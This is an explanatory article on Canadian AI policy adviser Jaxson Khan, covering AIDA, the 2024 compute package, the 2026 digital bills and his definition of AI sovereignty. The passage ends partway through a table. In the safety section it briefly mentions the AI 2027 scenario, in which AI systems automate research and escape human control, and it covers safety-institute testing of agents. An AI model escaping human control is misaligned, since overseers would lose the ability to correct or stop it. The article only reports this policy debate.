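# Jaxson Khan on Canadian AI policy and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

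## Khan's career and the AI files of the minister's office

Jaxson Khan is a Canadian technology policy adviser. He worked for François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister of innovation, science and industry, while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA, which never passed, would have been the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. Khan has since taken part regularly in the Canadian debate over AI, above all on AI sovereignty, by which he means a country's freedom from coercion through the AI it depends on. His views carry some weight because few people who publicly debate the government's AI programmes also worked in the minister's office while they were being developed. His own share of that work varies considerably from file to file.

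Khan came from start-ups. According to the Munk School's *Jaxson Khan* (2026), his biography at the University of Toronto's school of public policy, he was director of growth at Fable, an accessibility technology company, and co-created AskAI, an early Canadian podcast about AI that Microsoft sponsored. Wave's *Jaxson Khan*, an author note from his time in government, also lists Microsoft, Influitive and Paddle as earlier employers. In a 2025 podcast interview, Poets & Thinkers' *AI Sovereignty & the Literacy Gap*, Khan says he moved into government after an old friend heard that a federal minister wanted "basically a tech person that could own a few policy files". The files were AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and general innovation policy, and Khan calls the job a crash course in public policy.

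He has also been chief of staff at the Institute for Law & AI, which LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes as an independent think tank on the legal challenges AI poses. He now runs Aperture AI, a consultancy for companies, governments and non-profits. He is also a senior fellow and lecturer at the Munk School. According to Policy Options' *Jaxson Khan*, he co-directs a project on AI competitiveness there and co-wrote *Sovereign by Design*, a paper on Canada's options for AI sovereignty. *Jaxson Khan*, a speaker biography from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also lists a seat on Venture for Canada's AI advisory council.

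### The adviser's job, and when Khan held it

A Canadian minister relies on a department and a much smaller personal office. The department, in this case Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consists of permanent, non-partisan public servants. They do the analysis and prepare the proposal that the minister takes to cabinet. Once cabinet agrees, they instruct lawyers at the Department of Justice, who draft the bill.

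The minister's office is made up of political staff, called "exempt staff" because the ordinary rules of public-service hiring do not apply to them. Their jobs end when the minister leaves. A policy adviser there follows a set of files, meets the companies and advocates who want something from the minister, reads what the department sends, and recommends what to accept and what to challenge. Advisers can pass on the minister's wishes but cannot give officials orders. Khan ran into this limit when he tried to get the department to pull several data sources together, which he told Poets & Thinkers was so hard that he sometimes went around its hierarchy. An adviser can shape a bill considerably without writing any of it, and may leave little record of whether they did.

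Most of the records that mention Khan come from lobbying disclosure. The federal lobbying law, the Government of Canada's *An Act respecting lobbying* (1985), starts from the principle that the public should be able to know who lobbies office holders, and it requires lobbyists to report arranged conversations with ministers' staff, among others. A fuller record exists for Bill C-27, which contained AIDA. In November 2023, Champagne (2023) answered a request from the Commons industry committee with a list of 314 meetings that his office and department had held since tabling the bill. Khan's name appears beside 70 of them, with an asterisk marking him as exempt staff.

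Khan's earliest listed meeting was with the Alliance for Privacy and Innovation in Canada on 30 June 2022. Champagne had tabled the bill on 16 June, so Khan was in the job within two weeks of tabling. It is harder to say whether he started earlier, because the list begins only on 23 June. *New hires abound in Innovation Minister Champagne's team* (Ryckewaert, 2022) reported in February 2022 on a round of appointments that made Boyan Gerasimov director of policy, and Gerasimov later sat in on several of Khan's meetings. Khan may have arrived in time for the last of the drafting or after the text was finished, so crediting him with writing AIDA would be a guess.

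Khan seems to have left the post around the middle of 2024. The latest contact listed on Lobbied Canada's *Jaxson Khan*, a page on a third-party site that collects lobbying disclosures, came from Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, on 16 May 2024. In the 2025 interview, Khan said he had spent the past year or so travelling and consulting.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

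Bill C-27 combined a new private-sector privacy law, a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose fines, and AIDA. AIDA was narrower than its title suggests. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later testified that it covered only systems designed for use in interprovincial or international trade and commerce (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*). It did not apply to the federal public service, or to the defence department, the security establishment and the firms that supplied AI to them.

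Within that scope, a company responsible for an AI system would first have had to work out whether it was a "high-impact system", the class that carried most of the duties. If it was, the company would have had to:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of biased output;
- monitor whether those measures were working;
- keep records of all this;
- publish a plain-language description of the system, including its intended use and the measures against risk;
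- notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

Harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or their economic loss. Biased output meant output that disadvantaged people, without justification, on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits.

The minister would have enforced the act. He could have demanded records, ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill also allowed him to name an AI and Data Commissioner and delegate most of these powers to that person, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, with no independence from it.

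Scassa called the oversight limited and mostly light-touch. That fairly describes the routine oversight, but the maximum penalties were heavy. A company that broke the main duties risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. A few crimes, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did, carried fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent, and individuals could go to prison.

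The bill left the definition of "high-impact", its central term, to regulations, which would also have specified the required risk measures and how a scheme of administrative penalties would work. In a companion document of March 2023, ISED expected the regulations to take about two years after the bill passed, so nothing would apply before 2025. Although the bill stated the size of the fine, a company reading it in June 2022 could not tell whether it might have to pay.

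Champagne tried to close this gap in the autumn of 2023, with amendments that put a first list of high-impact uses into the act itself. The list had seven classes:

- decisions about employment;
- decisions about whether and how to provide services to a person;
- the use of biometric information;
- the moderation and ranking of online content;
- health care and emergency services;
- decisions by courts and administrative tribunals;
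- policing.

Scassa pointed out that the classes mostly concerned uses of AI on people, although industrial and manufacturing systems can carry serious risks too. The government could have added classes by regulation. The amendments also divided the duties among those who develop a system, those who put it on the market and those who run it, and created separate duties for general-purpose systems. The original text did not cover general-purpose systems because it came out five months before ChatGPT.

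The bill passed second reading, the Commons vote on its principle, in April 2023. The industry committee opened its hearings with Champagne that September. The committee had not finished its work on the bill when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, so the bill died.

The clearest evidence of Khan's role is the list of his meetings that Champagne provided, which gives names and dates but no subjects. Khan held 65 of the 70 meetings without a departmental official present. Most of the people he met came from companies or trade associations. Microsoft, his former employer, had eight meetings with him, and Shopify and the Canadian Marketing Association had five each. Microsoft had another seven meetings with officials or with Khan's colleagues, not counting a roundtable. Nine of Khan's 70 meetings were with academics or public-interest groups: five with Scassa, three with the Public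 Interest Advocacy Centre and one with the Canadian Civil Liberties Association.

ISED officials held most of the meetings with AI researchers and labs. The officials, very often Surdas Mohit, met Timnit Gebru, Hugging Face, DeepMind, OpenAI, Cohere and the research institutes Mila and Vector. Khan attended none of those meetings, though he met the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research twice. This evidence suggests that he was the person in the minister's office who heard complaints from business, while officials handled the more technical discussions about AI.

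Many of those complaints must have been about privacy, since marketers, payment firms such as Square, Stripe and Affirm, and the automobile associations had at least as much at stake in the privacy part of the bill as in AIDA. Khan's own account is consistent with this. He told Poets & Thinkers about "a privacy law that I helped work on", and when describing the attempt to pass privacy and AI law together he said "we", without singling out any work on the AI part.

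The meeting that seems most likely to have concerned AIDA took place on 21 April 2023, when Khan, Gerasimov and the ISED official Samir Chhabra met Workday, which sells software for managing employees. Workday's lobbying registration, as reproduced by Lobbied Canada, names AIDA, and employment was one of the seven classes that Champagne proposed a few months later. But a registration lists everything a lobbyist may want to raise, not what was discussed at a particular meeting. Champagne wrote that the 314 meetings had helped to inform the amendments, so something Khan heard probably ended up in them, though no public source shows what. The Munk School biography does not mention AIDA.

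### The voluntary code

With AIDA at least two years from taking effect, and generative AI already in wide use, ISED wanted something in the meantime. On 27 September 2023 Champagne announced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or operate advanced generative AI systems. Signatories committed themselves to work towards six outcomes:

- **Accountability:** a risk-management system in proportion to the risks, with clear roles for staff.
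- **Safety:** an assessment of foreseeable misuse and harm before release.
- **Fairness and equity:** checks for bias in the training data and in the output.
- **Transparency:** published information on what a system can and cannot do, and work on a way to detect the content it generates.
- **Human oversight and monitoring:** attention to harmful uses after release.
- **Validity and robustness:** tests against deliberate attack, and cybersecurity to match.

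ISED could not fine companies for breaking the code, and no regulator checked whether they followed it. Most early signatories were Canadian, including Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText, Telus and Coveo. ISED held six roundtables on the code in the two months before the launch. Champagne listed Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon Web Services, BlackBerry and Anthropic as participants in the one on 13 September. Of those six companies, only BlackBerry signed at the launch, and IBM signed in December.

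Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, attended all six roundtables, three of them with Chhabra and Mohit, but Khan attended none. In the same weeks, Khan met OpenText, Microsoft, Google and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, and on 11 September he met Shopify with Champagne and Schaan, so the code may well have come up. Khan does not appear to have commented on the code publicly.

### The $2.4 billion package

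Khan's strongest documented claim concerns the AI package of about $2.4 billion that the government announced in April 2024, shortly before the federal budget. By far the largest share went to compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute: new Canadian capacity, and help for firms and researchers with its cost | $2 billion |
| Regional agencies, for AI start-ups and adoption | $200 million |
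| Help for smaller companies to build and adopt AI | $100 million |
| Training for workers whom AI may displace | $50 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) | $50 million |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, to enforce AIDA | $5.1 million |

The last line funded an office that AIDA would have created, but Parliament never created it. The package was large by Canadian standards. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the minister who now holds the AI portfolio, put federal investment in AI since 2017 at $3 billion. If that figure includes the whole package, one budget supplied four-fifths of it.

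Khan's biographies describe this work slightly differently. The Munk School biography says he "played a pivotal role" in designing a "$2.4 billion AI Sovereign Compute Strategy". *Jaxson Khan*, his guest page on the Poets & Thinkers podcast site, describes the $2.4 billion as an investment in compute, adoption and safety. The guest page is correct, because the compute strategy accounted for only $2 billion of that sum. Both biographies use the word "pivotal", but the subject usually supplies biographies of this kind.

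Some evidence still supports the claim. In the interview, Khan talks about the compute programme as an insider. He recalls start-ups and larger Canadian firms repeatedly telling the government that compute cost too much, and says that to those looking at the problem it seemed potentially "a home run to invest in". The lobbying disclosures are also consistent with the claim. Gomez, whose company trains large models and needs a great deal of compute, contacted Khan on 9 and 16 May 2024, a month after the announcement. The Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies and has lobbied on the compute strategy, is tied with Microsoft as his most frequent contact on Lobbied Canada, with 11 contacts each. This evidence suggests that Khan worked on the compute file, but it doesn't show who designed what. He has claimed a much larger role in the compute programme than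 in AIDA.

The Munk School biography lists "passing major reforms to the Competition Act", Canada's law on mergers and monopolies, alongside the compute strategy, but does not specify which reforms. Parliament passed two large sets in those years, in December 2023 and June 2024. Together they abolished a defence that had allowed harmful mergers on grounds of efficiency, and made it easier to challenge mergers that produce very large market shares. Several ministers and departments worked on those bills, and the biography is the only source for Khan's part in them.

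CAISI came last, in November 2024, when Champagne launched it to study and test the risks of advanced AI. Its $50 million is spread over five years. (A US government body has the same initials.) CAISI is part of ISED. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research runs a programme of independent research for it, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Khan has since spoken in favour of such institutes, but he had probably left the minister's office several months before this one opened, so any part he played would have been in securing its budget.

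## Why AIDA failed, and what Khan wants from AI law and safety policy

Khan thinks AIDA failed because the government tried to pass privacy and AI law together in one three-part bill, which was "too big, too unwieldy" for members of Parliament to absorb in a reasonable time. He said this to Poets & Thinkers, probably in mid-2025, judging by the news he mentions, including that spring's White House order on AI education. He would have preferred to pass one substantial law at a time, but he also warned against splitting the subject into too many pieces.

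This explanation is partly right, but Khan has some reason to prefer it. He used to work on the minister's staff, and it attributes the failure to how the bill was packaged rather than to what it contained.

### How much the size of the bill explains

The industry committee went through Bill C-27's clauses in order, starting with privacy. It got stuck on the proposed privacy tribunal and never reached AIDA's clauses. The Speaker of the House had already treated AIDA as a separate subject, giving MPs one vote on the privacy parts at second reading and another on AIDA. So splitting C-27 into two bills, perhaps in front of two committees, would have been practical.

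But a bill without AIDA attached could fail too. The government had already tried a smaller one, Bill C-11, tabled in November 2020, which contained a privacy law and a tribunal but no AI act. It died when Justin Trudeau called an election the following summer, before any committee had studied it. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, counts this year's privacy bill as the third attempt in six years.

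Other explanations concern what was in AIDA and how ISED prepared it. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that a series of missed opportunities delayed the act so long that it died. They also point out how much of the bill the government tied to economic development. The clearest missed opportunity was consultation. ISED did not consult the public before tabling AIDA, and the 314 meetings Champagne listed all came afterwards. Critics therefore raised basic objections in committee that officials could have heard a year or two earlier. Splitting the bill would have helped here only if ministers had used the extra time to consult, which they could have done because the privacy part had already been through one Parliament and the AI part was new.

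The amendments caused a further delay. Champagne promised them at the committee's first hearing in September 2023, but the full text of the AIDA changes arrived only in late November. For two months, witnesses commented on wording the minister had said he would replace. A stand-alone AIDA would have needed much the same rewrite to cover general-purpose systems, but the privacy law would not have had to wait for it.

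Splitting the bill would not have addressed two other complaints, because both were about AIDA's own text. Critics objected that AIDA left too much to regulations, and that its commissioner would have worked inside the department whose job is to promote the AI industry.

The bill died when prorogation formally ended the parliamentary session, more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced. A dispute over government documents had blocked most business in the Commons since late September 2024, so even a finished committee report would probably not have moved the bill forward that autumn. A separate privacy bill might have passed before the blockage began, but a separate AIDA seems less likely to have done so, given its missing definitions and late amendments. Khan's diagnosis therefore fits the privacy law better than the AI act.

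### Privacy first, and consent for the decisions that matter

Khan would start again with privacy. The federal privacy law for companies dates from 2000, before the iPhone and social media, and he calls its age a travesty. He complains that major privacy breaches in Canada have had no consequences, while regulators in Britain and Europe have acted on comparable cases, sometimes against the same company. He wants clear rules that are easy to follow and real penalties for serious violations. He also wants exemptions for socially useful work with health data or in open banking, which lets customers share their bank records with other firms.

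Khan's most developed idea is "meaningful consent". Canadian and European privacy law both rely heavily on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. Khan thinks Europe has shown how this goes wrong.

When someone opens a news site to read one article, a banner may ask them to accept cookies from the site and its advertising partners. They don't know what the partners will do with the data, little seems to depend on the answer, and they will see several more banners that day, so they click "accept" without learning anything.

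If the same person applies for a loan, the bank might use an AI system to review their financial records and recommend a decision. Before running the system, the bank could tell them which records it will use and how much weight the recommendation carries. This time the applicant has a reason to read the notice, because they could correct a mistake in the records, ask for a person to look at the file, or try another bank. Khan wants privacy law to focus on cases like the loan application, or a hospital's use of data analysis to decide on someone's care, and to stop treating a newsletter sign-up as equally serious.

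This is less of a break with Europe than he suggests. The cookie rule comes from a separate European directive on electronic communications, not from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Khan blames for the banners. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and its preamble gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Consent also protects the loan applicant less than it appears to. Someone who refuses may not get the loan, so the choice isn't very free. Consent also doesn't make the bank's system accurate. If the system underrates people from certain neighbourhoods, the bank will turn some of them down unfairly even if every applicant has given fully informed consent. To prevent that, somebody has to test the system, which AIDA would have required for high-impact systems.

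Khan mentioned differential privacy as an option to look into for replacing notice and consent. It guarantees mathematically that adding or removing any one person's record in a database changes the probability of any computed result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise. Differential privacy suits a hospital that wants to publish statistics about its patients without exposing any of them. It can't do much for the loan applicant, because the bank needs accurate information about one particular person, which the noise is meant to hide.

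### The forecast and the bills of 2026

In the same interview, Khan told business leaders not to expect serious AI regulation soon. He argued that the United States and China had both pulled back, so any rules would probably be lighter and aimed at specific problems. He welcomed that, and gave non-consensual deepfakes and the copying of creators' voices without permission as examples of practices to stop.

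Khan was right about the narrow approach. The national AI strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026. Mach (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* that technology lawyers expected safeguards to come through several laws rather than a new general act. The government had already taken up one of his examples in December 2025 by proposing, in Bill C-16, to extend the crime of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes. Two larger bills followed the strategy within days.

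The first was Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, tabled on 10 June. Most attention went to its requirement that platforms block users under 16, which CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) led with. But the bill also covers the major AI chatbots. Their operators would owe a legal duty of care and need a child-friendly safety plan that satisfies a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year. The Liberals now have a majority, so the government can decide which amendments pass.

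Bill C-36, tabled on 15 June, is the new privacy bill. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes it as narrower and more focused than C-27 because it enacts privacy law alone. It includes much of what Khan asked for. Gowling WLG, another firm, lists formal recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, provisions on automated decisions, and penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, rising to $25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences. These maximums are the same as AIDA's. The change on consent is smaller because, as Fasken notes, the new law would still be consent-based. The bill has moved more slowly than C-34. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) recorded no second-reading debate by late July, and the bill was still at second reading in late August.

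"Lighter" is harder to defend than "narrow", because C-34 also carries penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, and a ban on accounts for everyone under 16 is a heavy rule. Khan's prediction of a long wait has held up better. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the new privacy regulator will take years to set up, which would delay the law's real effect from 2027 to 2030 or later.

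These bills are also a fair test of Khan's advice to split things up, because the government has now followed it, but the old complaints have returned. During the Commons debate on C-34, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) found that the bill still left dozens of important questions to regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages.

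The regulator is also contentious again. C-34 and C-36 are not entirely separate, because they would share a single commission, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains. The digital rights group OpenMedia objects that C-36 would take enforcement of private-sector privacy law away from the independent Privacy Commissioner. According to OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, that role would go to a commission appointed by cabinet that reports to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Critics made a similar objection to AIDA's commissioner. Experts are divided on the plan, and some praised it in Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. Smaller bills may get through Parliament faster, but they don't settle who should enforce the rules or how much the rules should specify.

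### The case for a general law

Some critics of AIDA wanted a stronger general law, and the 2026 bills do not provide one. For example, AIDA would probably have treated software that ranks job applicants as high-impact, and the seller would have had to look for biased output and reduce it. Neither C-34 nor C-36 recreates that general duty. Human rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, but it depends largely on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know how the software scored them.

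A rights-based law would deal with this by giving people the same protections wherever a system makes an important decision about them. They could find out that the system was used, get an explanation, challenge the result and complain to an independent body. Supporters can also argue that Parliament passes narrow laws, such as those on deepfakes, after people have been hurt, while a general duty to assess risks would apply to new problems before anyone has identified them.

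AIDA does little to support the case for this kind of law, because it was general but not rights-based. It gave duties to companies and powers to the minister, but it gave individuals harmed by an AI system no right to bring a complaint. It also was not written with general-purpose systems in mind, which weakens the claim that a general law will be ready for the next problem.

Khan has not answered the rights-based case directly, but his remarks contain two replies. The first is that most uses of AI are harmless, so strict rules for everything would be a mistake. This has little force against AIDA, which put most of its duties on high-impact systems. The second is that Canada should pass an imperfect law that is better than the present one, then improve it. This reply is stronger, because Canada has been trying to replace its privacy law since 2020 and has not yet succeeded. But it addresses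 only what Parliament can pass. It doesn't settle who will check the software for the job applicant, and a set of narrow laws could leave that question open for a long time.

### Education before regulation

Asked what today's governments would regret in ten years or more, Khan named AI education, where he thinks Canada could have led the world but has fallen behind. He doubted that anyone would regret not imposing severe rules straight away.

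His evidence was that fewer than 25 per cent of Canadians have any training in AI, formal or informal. He attributed the figure to a report he had worked on, published the week before the interview. The number probably comes from a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 24 per cent of Canadian respondents said they had received AI training, against 39 per cent worldwide. Respondents reported their own training, so the survey measures how many people remember being trained, which is only weak evidence of how many understand the technology.

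Khan expects AI education to make people trust AI more, and so use it more. He also expects it to help them check whether a picture or a claim is real and prepare for changes in their jobs. He says good teaching material already exists, but funding and distribution are lacking. He praised the White House order on AI education in schools as an example to follow.

Khan told the podcast that governments and companies had jumped to industrial investment and safety and had neglected education. That description fits the 2024 federal AI package, which his own biographies credit him with helping to design. Training received about 2 per cent of the package, and none of that was for the general public.

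A mass programme would also be hard for Ottawa to run, because the provinces control the schools. The same problem has come up with C-34. MediaPolicy.ca reports that a doctor from Toronto's children's hospital urged the heritage committee to pair the bill with education for young people about life online, and notes that media literacy is a provincial matter. Khan doesn't address this division of powers in his remarks.

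Education can't prevent all of these harms. It may help a viewer recognise a deepfake, but the person in the deepfake suffers whether or not anyone believes it. The loan applicant can understand machine learning and still get a bad score from a flawed model. Khan seems to accept this for deepfakes, since he also wants a law against them. He earns his living by helping organisations adopt AI, which public education would make easier, though that doesn't make him wrong about education.

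### Superintelligence, testing and CAISI

Khan is generally relaxed about AI, but not about the most extreme risks. He told Poets & Thinkers that policymakers should take seriously even a remote possibility of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or of unforeseen uses that cause mass harm. He mentioned conversations with some of the field's founding researchers, as well as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon escape human control. He did not put a probability on any of this. He sees AI as a dual-use technology, capable of great good or great harm, and thinks most people will only ever encounter the harmless uses.

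He does think government-funded safety institutes are probably helpful, and he supports testing the most powerful models before release. He found the leading companies willing to take part, and even useful, pointing to the first global AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023.

He did not say whether testing should be compulsory, which matters a great deal for the risks he has in mind. If an institute's tests showed that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, a voluntary arrangement would leave the developer free to delay the release, fix the problem, or go ahead. AIDA's stop-use orders would at least have given the minister some power to intervene, though perhaps not over a general-purpose model. Laws against deepfakes and cloned voices contain nothing comparable. Khan's preference for narrow laws is therefore hard to reconcile with his concern about superintelligence,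 and he has not explained how he would do so.

CAISI, the safety institute that serves as Canada's testing body, opened after Khan left government. In an August 2026 article for Policy Options, he wrote that CAISI "will gain far more by working alongside an allied network than working alone". The article is mainly about how Canada should buy and build AI, and gives safety testing as one example of work to share with allies. It also proposes that a group of middle powers align their safety standards.

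The budgets support Khan's argument. CAISI's funding averages about $10 million a year, while Britain initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute. Testing an advanced model takes a lot of compute, the developer's cooperation, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. A small institute will struggle to get all of these by itself.

CAISI has worked this way from the beginning. Canada was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise in which Canada and other participants tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Part of the aim was to learn how to run such tests consistently, since an agent that behaves safely in English may not in another language. CAISI also joined the Alignment Project,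 a fund led by the British institute that pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

Working through allies carries the risk that their priorities will change. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission closer to industry and national security. A Canadian institute that relied mainly on American testing would have had to adjust to those new priorities. A network of allies also can't supply legal authority. Because AIDA did not pass, no general AI law requires developers to give Canada's CAISI a model before release, so its access depends on what companies agree to and what its partners share.

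## What Khan means by AI sovereignty

Journalists credit Khan above all with the Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, the $2 billion core of the 2024 AI package. In *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for AI sovereignty*, Hemmadi (2026) calls him one of the strategy's key architects, along with Sean Mullin, an economist who had advised the prime minister's office. Khan's later writing on sovereignty, much of it with Mullin, starts from the same problem as the strategy.

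### The compute strategy

Khan told Poets & Thinkers that Canada ranks very high for AI talent but has always been short of capital, much of which goes to Silicon Valley. AI makes this shortage worse because training and running large models takes expensive hardware. He wanted subsidies to help start-ups buy compute straight away. New Canadian data centres would take longer, but could eventually rent compute to start-ups and researchers below the market price.

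The strategy follows this plan fairly closely. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the money into three parts.

| Part | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | $700 million | Help companies and consortia build or expand commercial AI data centres |
| Public infrastructure | $1 billion | A Canadian-owned supercomputer, a smaller secure facility, and $200 million to expand existing public systems quickly |
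| AI Compute Access Fund | $300 million | Help smaller firms pay for compute |

Champagne launched the strategy in December 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024). Khan had probably left by then, and a public consultation that summer had also shaped the details.

Khan describes the aim as a base supply of compute for researchers, start-ups and sensitive government work. He never expected it to replace the hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He said the government would never have enough capital for that, and that the benefits wouldn't justify the cost.

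Within weeks of the budget, University of Waterloo professors Blit and Lin (2024) criticized the plan in *Canada's planned $2.4-billion artificial intelligence investment is already mostly obsolete*. They pointed out that Meta alone would have about US$30 billion worth of computing power by the end of 2024. Meta had also just released Llama 3, a strong model that anyone could download and adapt for free, so a Canadian equivalent would struggle to earn money. Blit and Lin preferred to spend on AI education, industry adoption and companies that build applications.

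This is a good argument against a national rival to Llama, but Khan was defending something more modest. A researcher who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and Blit and Lin themselves expected most of the compute Canada needed to go to running models. Their complaint about the balance of the package is harder to answer, especially since Khan now thinks governments will regret neglecting AI education.

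Some of the money has reached existing institutions. The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) lists $85 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports academic computing, and $60 million for the national AI institutes. The University of Toronto is receiving $42.5 million through the Alliance to expand its systems.

The public supercomputer is much further off. Its budget has grown from $705 million to about $890 million over seven years, according to ISED's *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026). Applications to build it closed only on 1 June 2026, and BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* reports that applicants had to plan for significant service within 18 months of being chosen. In November, the government pledged another 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. Nichols's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's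 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) described smaller start-ups as still crowded out, so the shortage Khan heard about in office has not gone away.

The best-known commercial project is a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Ottawa committed $240 million to Cohere, the centre's main customer, but an American company, CoreWeave, operates the site. *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report by the Canadian bank RBC, notes that this arrangement has raised questions about how much Canadian ownership is necessary. The amount needed depends on how one defines sovereignty.

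### Freedom from coercion

In the 2025 podcast, Khan divided sovereignty into three areas that Canada should protect:

- **Critical technology and intellectual property.** Canadian firms should own some essential component, perhaps in the chips that run AI models or the optical links between them. His example was ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips possible. If American industry depended on a Canadian part in this way, Canada would be in a stronger position in the trade war.
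- **Data and compute.** Canadian companies should own some of the servers in Canada, especially for sensitive government work. But Khan thought complete data sovereignty would be too expensive, and he welcomed large data centres from the American giants. A modern privacy law came before any of the building.
- **Culture.** Training data should include English Canadian and Quebec material, so that models trained mostly on American text don't dilute Canadian culture. Indigenous and Inuit communities should own and control their data.

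By March 2026, when Khan and Mullin published *Sovereign by Design*, Khan had settled on defining AI sovereignty as freedom from coercion, meaning a country's ability to arrange its dependencies so that others can't use them as leverage. Under this definition, Canada could rely on foreign suppliers for most of its AI and still be sovereign, as long as no supplier, or government behind it, could coerce Canada by threatening to withhold something it needed.

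Another country could coerce Canada without completely shutting off its access to AI. At an August 2026 webinar, Khan said he worried less about a foreign "kill switch" than about Canadians losing their place in the queue for new models (Lowey, 2026, *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*). The United States or China might keep the best ones for itself on national-security grounds. If Canada owned its data centres but couldn't get competitive AI, it would be sovereign only in name.

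This definition separates sovereignty from three things that people often confuse with it, one of which is self-sufficiency. At the Munk School's launch event for *Sovereign by Design* on 30 March 2026, Khan said that Nvidia designs almost all advanced chips and that one company in Taiwan, which needs ASML's machines, makes most of them. Lowey (2026), in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*, reports that Khan doubted Canada could make much difference to this within five to ten years.

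Data residency only means that the servers are in Canada. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they store it. A province that keeps its medical records in a Microsoft data centre in Quebec has data residency, but a US court can still order Microsoft to hand them over.

Favouring Canadian firms is also different from sovereignty. It may be good economic policy, but a Canadian supplier that runs on American chips and an American cloud is exposed to the same pressure as its customers. A foreign supplier can sometimes reduce the risk. Janice Stein, the Munk School's founding director, said at the launch that a Korean cloud provider is not equivalent to an American one if the measure is freedom from coercion.

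In *Canadian AI sovereignty*, a brief for the consultancy Deloitte, Khan and Jancik also distinguish "sovereign ownership" from "sovereign requirements". Sovereign ownership means that Canadian-owned firms headquartered in Canada develop and run the whole system within the country. Sovereign requirements are rules that a foreign supplier can also meet, such as Canadian standards, data access limited to Canadian authorities, and multiple suppliers for critical systems. The Cambridge data centre fails the ownership standard because CoreWeave runs it, but it could still meet sovereign requirements if its contracts and technical controls were strong enough.

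The Deloitte brief defines sovereignty as control over how AI is developed and used, and over where data and computing are located. This is close to freedom from coercion but not the same, because Canada could have complete legal control of a data centre and still be unable to replace its chips if the United States restricted exports.

### The weak layers of the AI stack

*Sovereign by Design* applies the definition to the AI stack, the layers of technology that AI depends on. Mullin and Khan divide the stack into seven layers: data and its governance, physical infrastructure, computing hardware, cloud infrastructure, foundation models, model operations, and applications. They rate each layer on five dimensions: jurisdictional, operational, technological, societal and economic. RBC, which reprints the grid of ratings, explains that a rating depends on how much Canada relies on foreigners,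 how few suppliers there are, and how easily it could switch. "Low" means Canada has its own capacity or ready substitutes. "Critical" means it has few workable substitutes at home or among allies, and losing access could halt or badly damage its AI.

The two worst layers are cloud infrastructure and computing hardware, which the Munk School (2026) calls critical chokepoints. Market shares alone can't explain this. RBC estimates that three American firms receive about 85 per cent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, but three American firms also account for about 88 per cent of businesses' use of foundation models. The difference is probably that models are easier to replace than data centres. Canada has Cohere, and anyone can download an open model and keep using it even if its developer later withdraws it.

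Canadians own more than half of the data centres in the country, but Khan said at the launch that these are generally not the most advanced. He knew of only one Canadian company, ThinkOn, with federal approval to sell cloud services to the government. Canada is stronger in clean energy, research talent and applications, where Khan sees its broadest opportunity.

Canada's dependency may be more extreme in hardware, but the country can do more about cloud, and Mullin and Khan make cloud a priority. They propose three cloud models, and Digital Journal's *Canada helped invent AI, but may end up renting it back* matches them to the sensitivity of the work.

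| Model | Who runs the cloud | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
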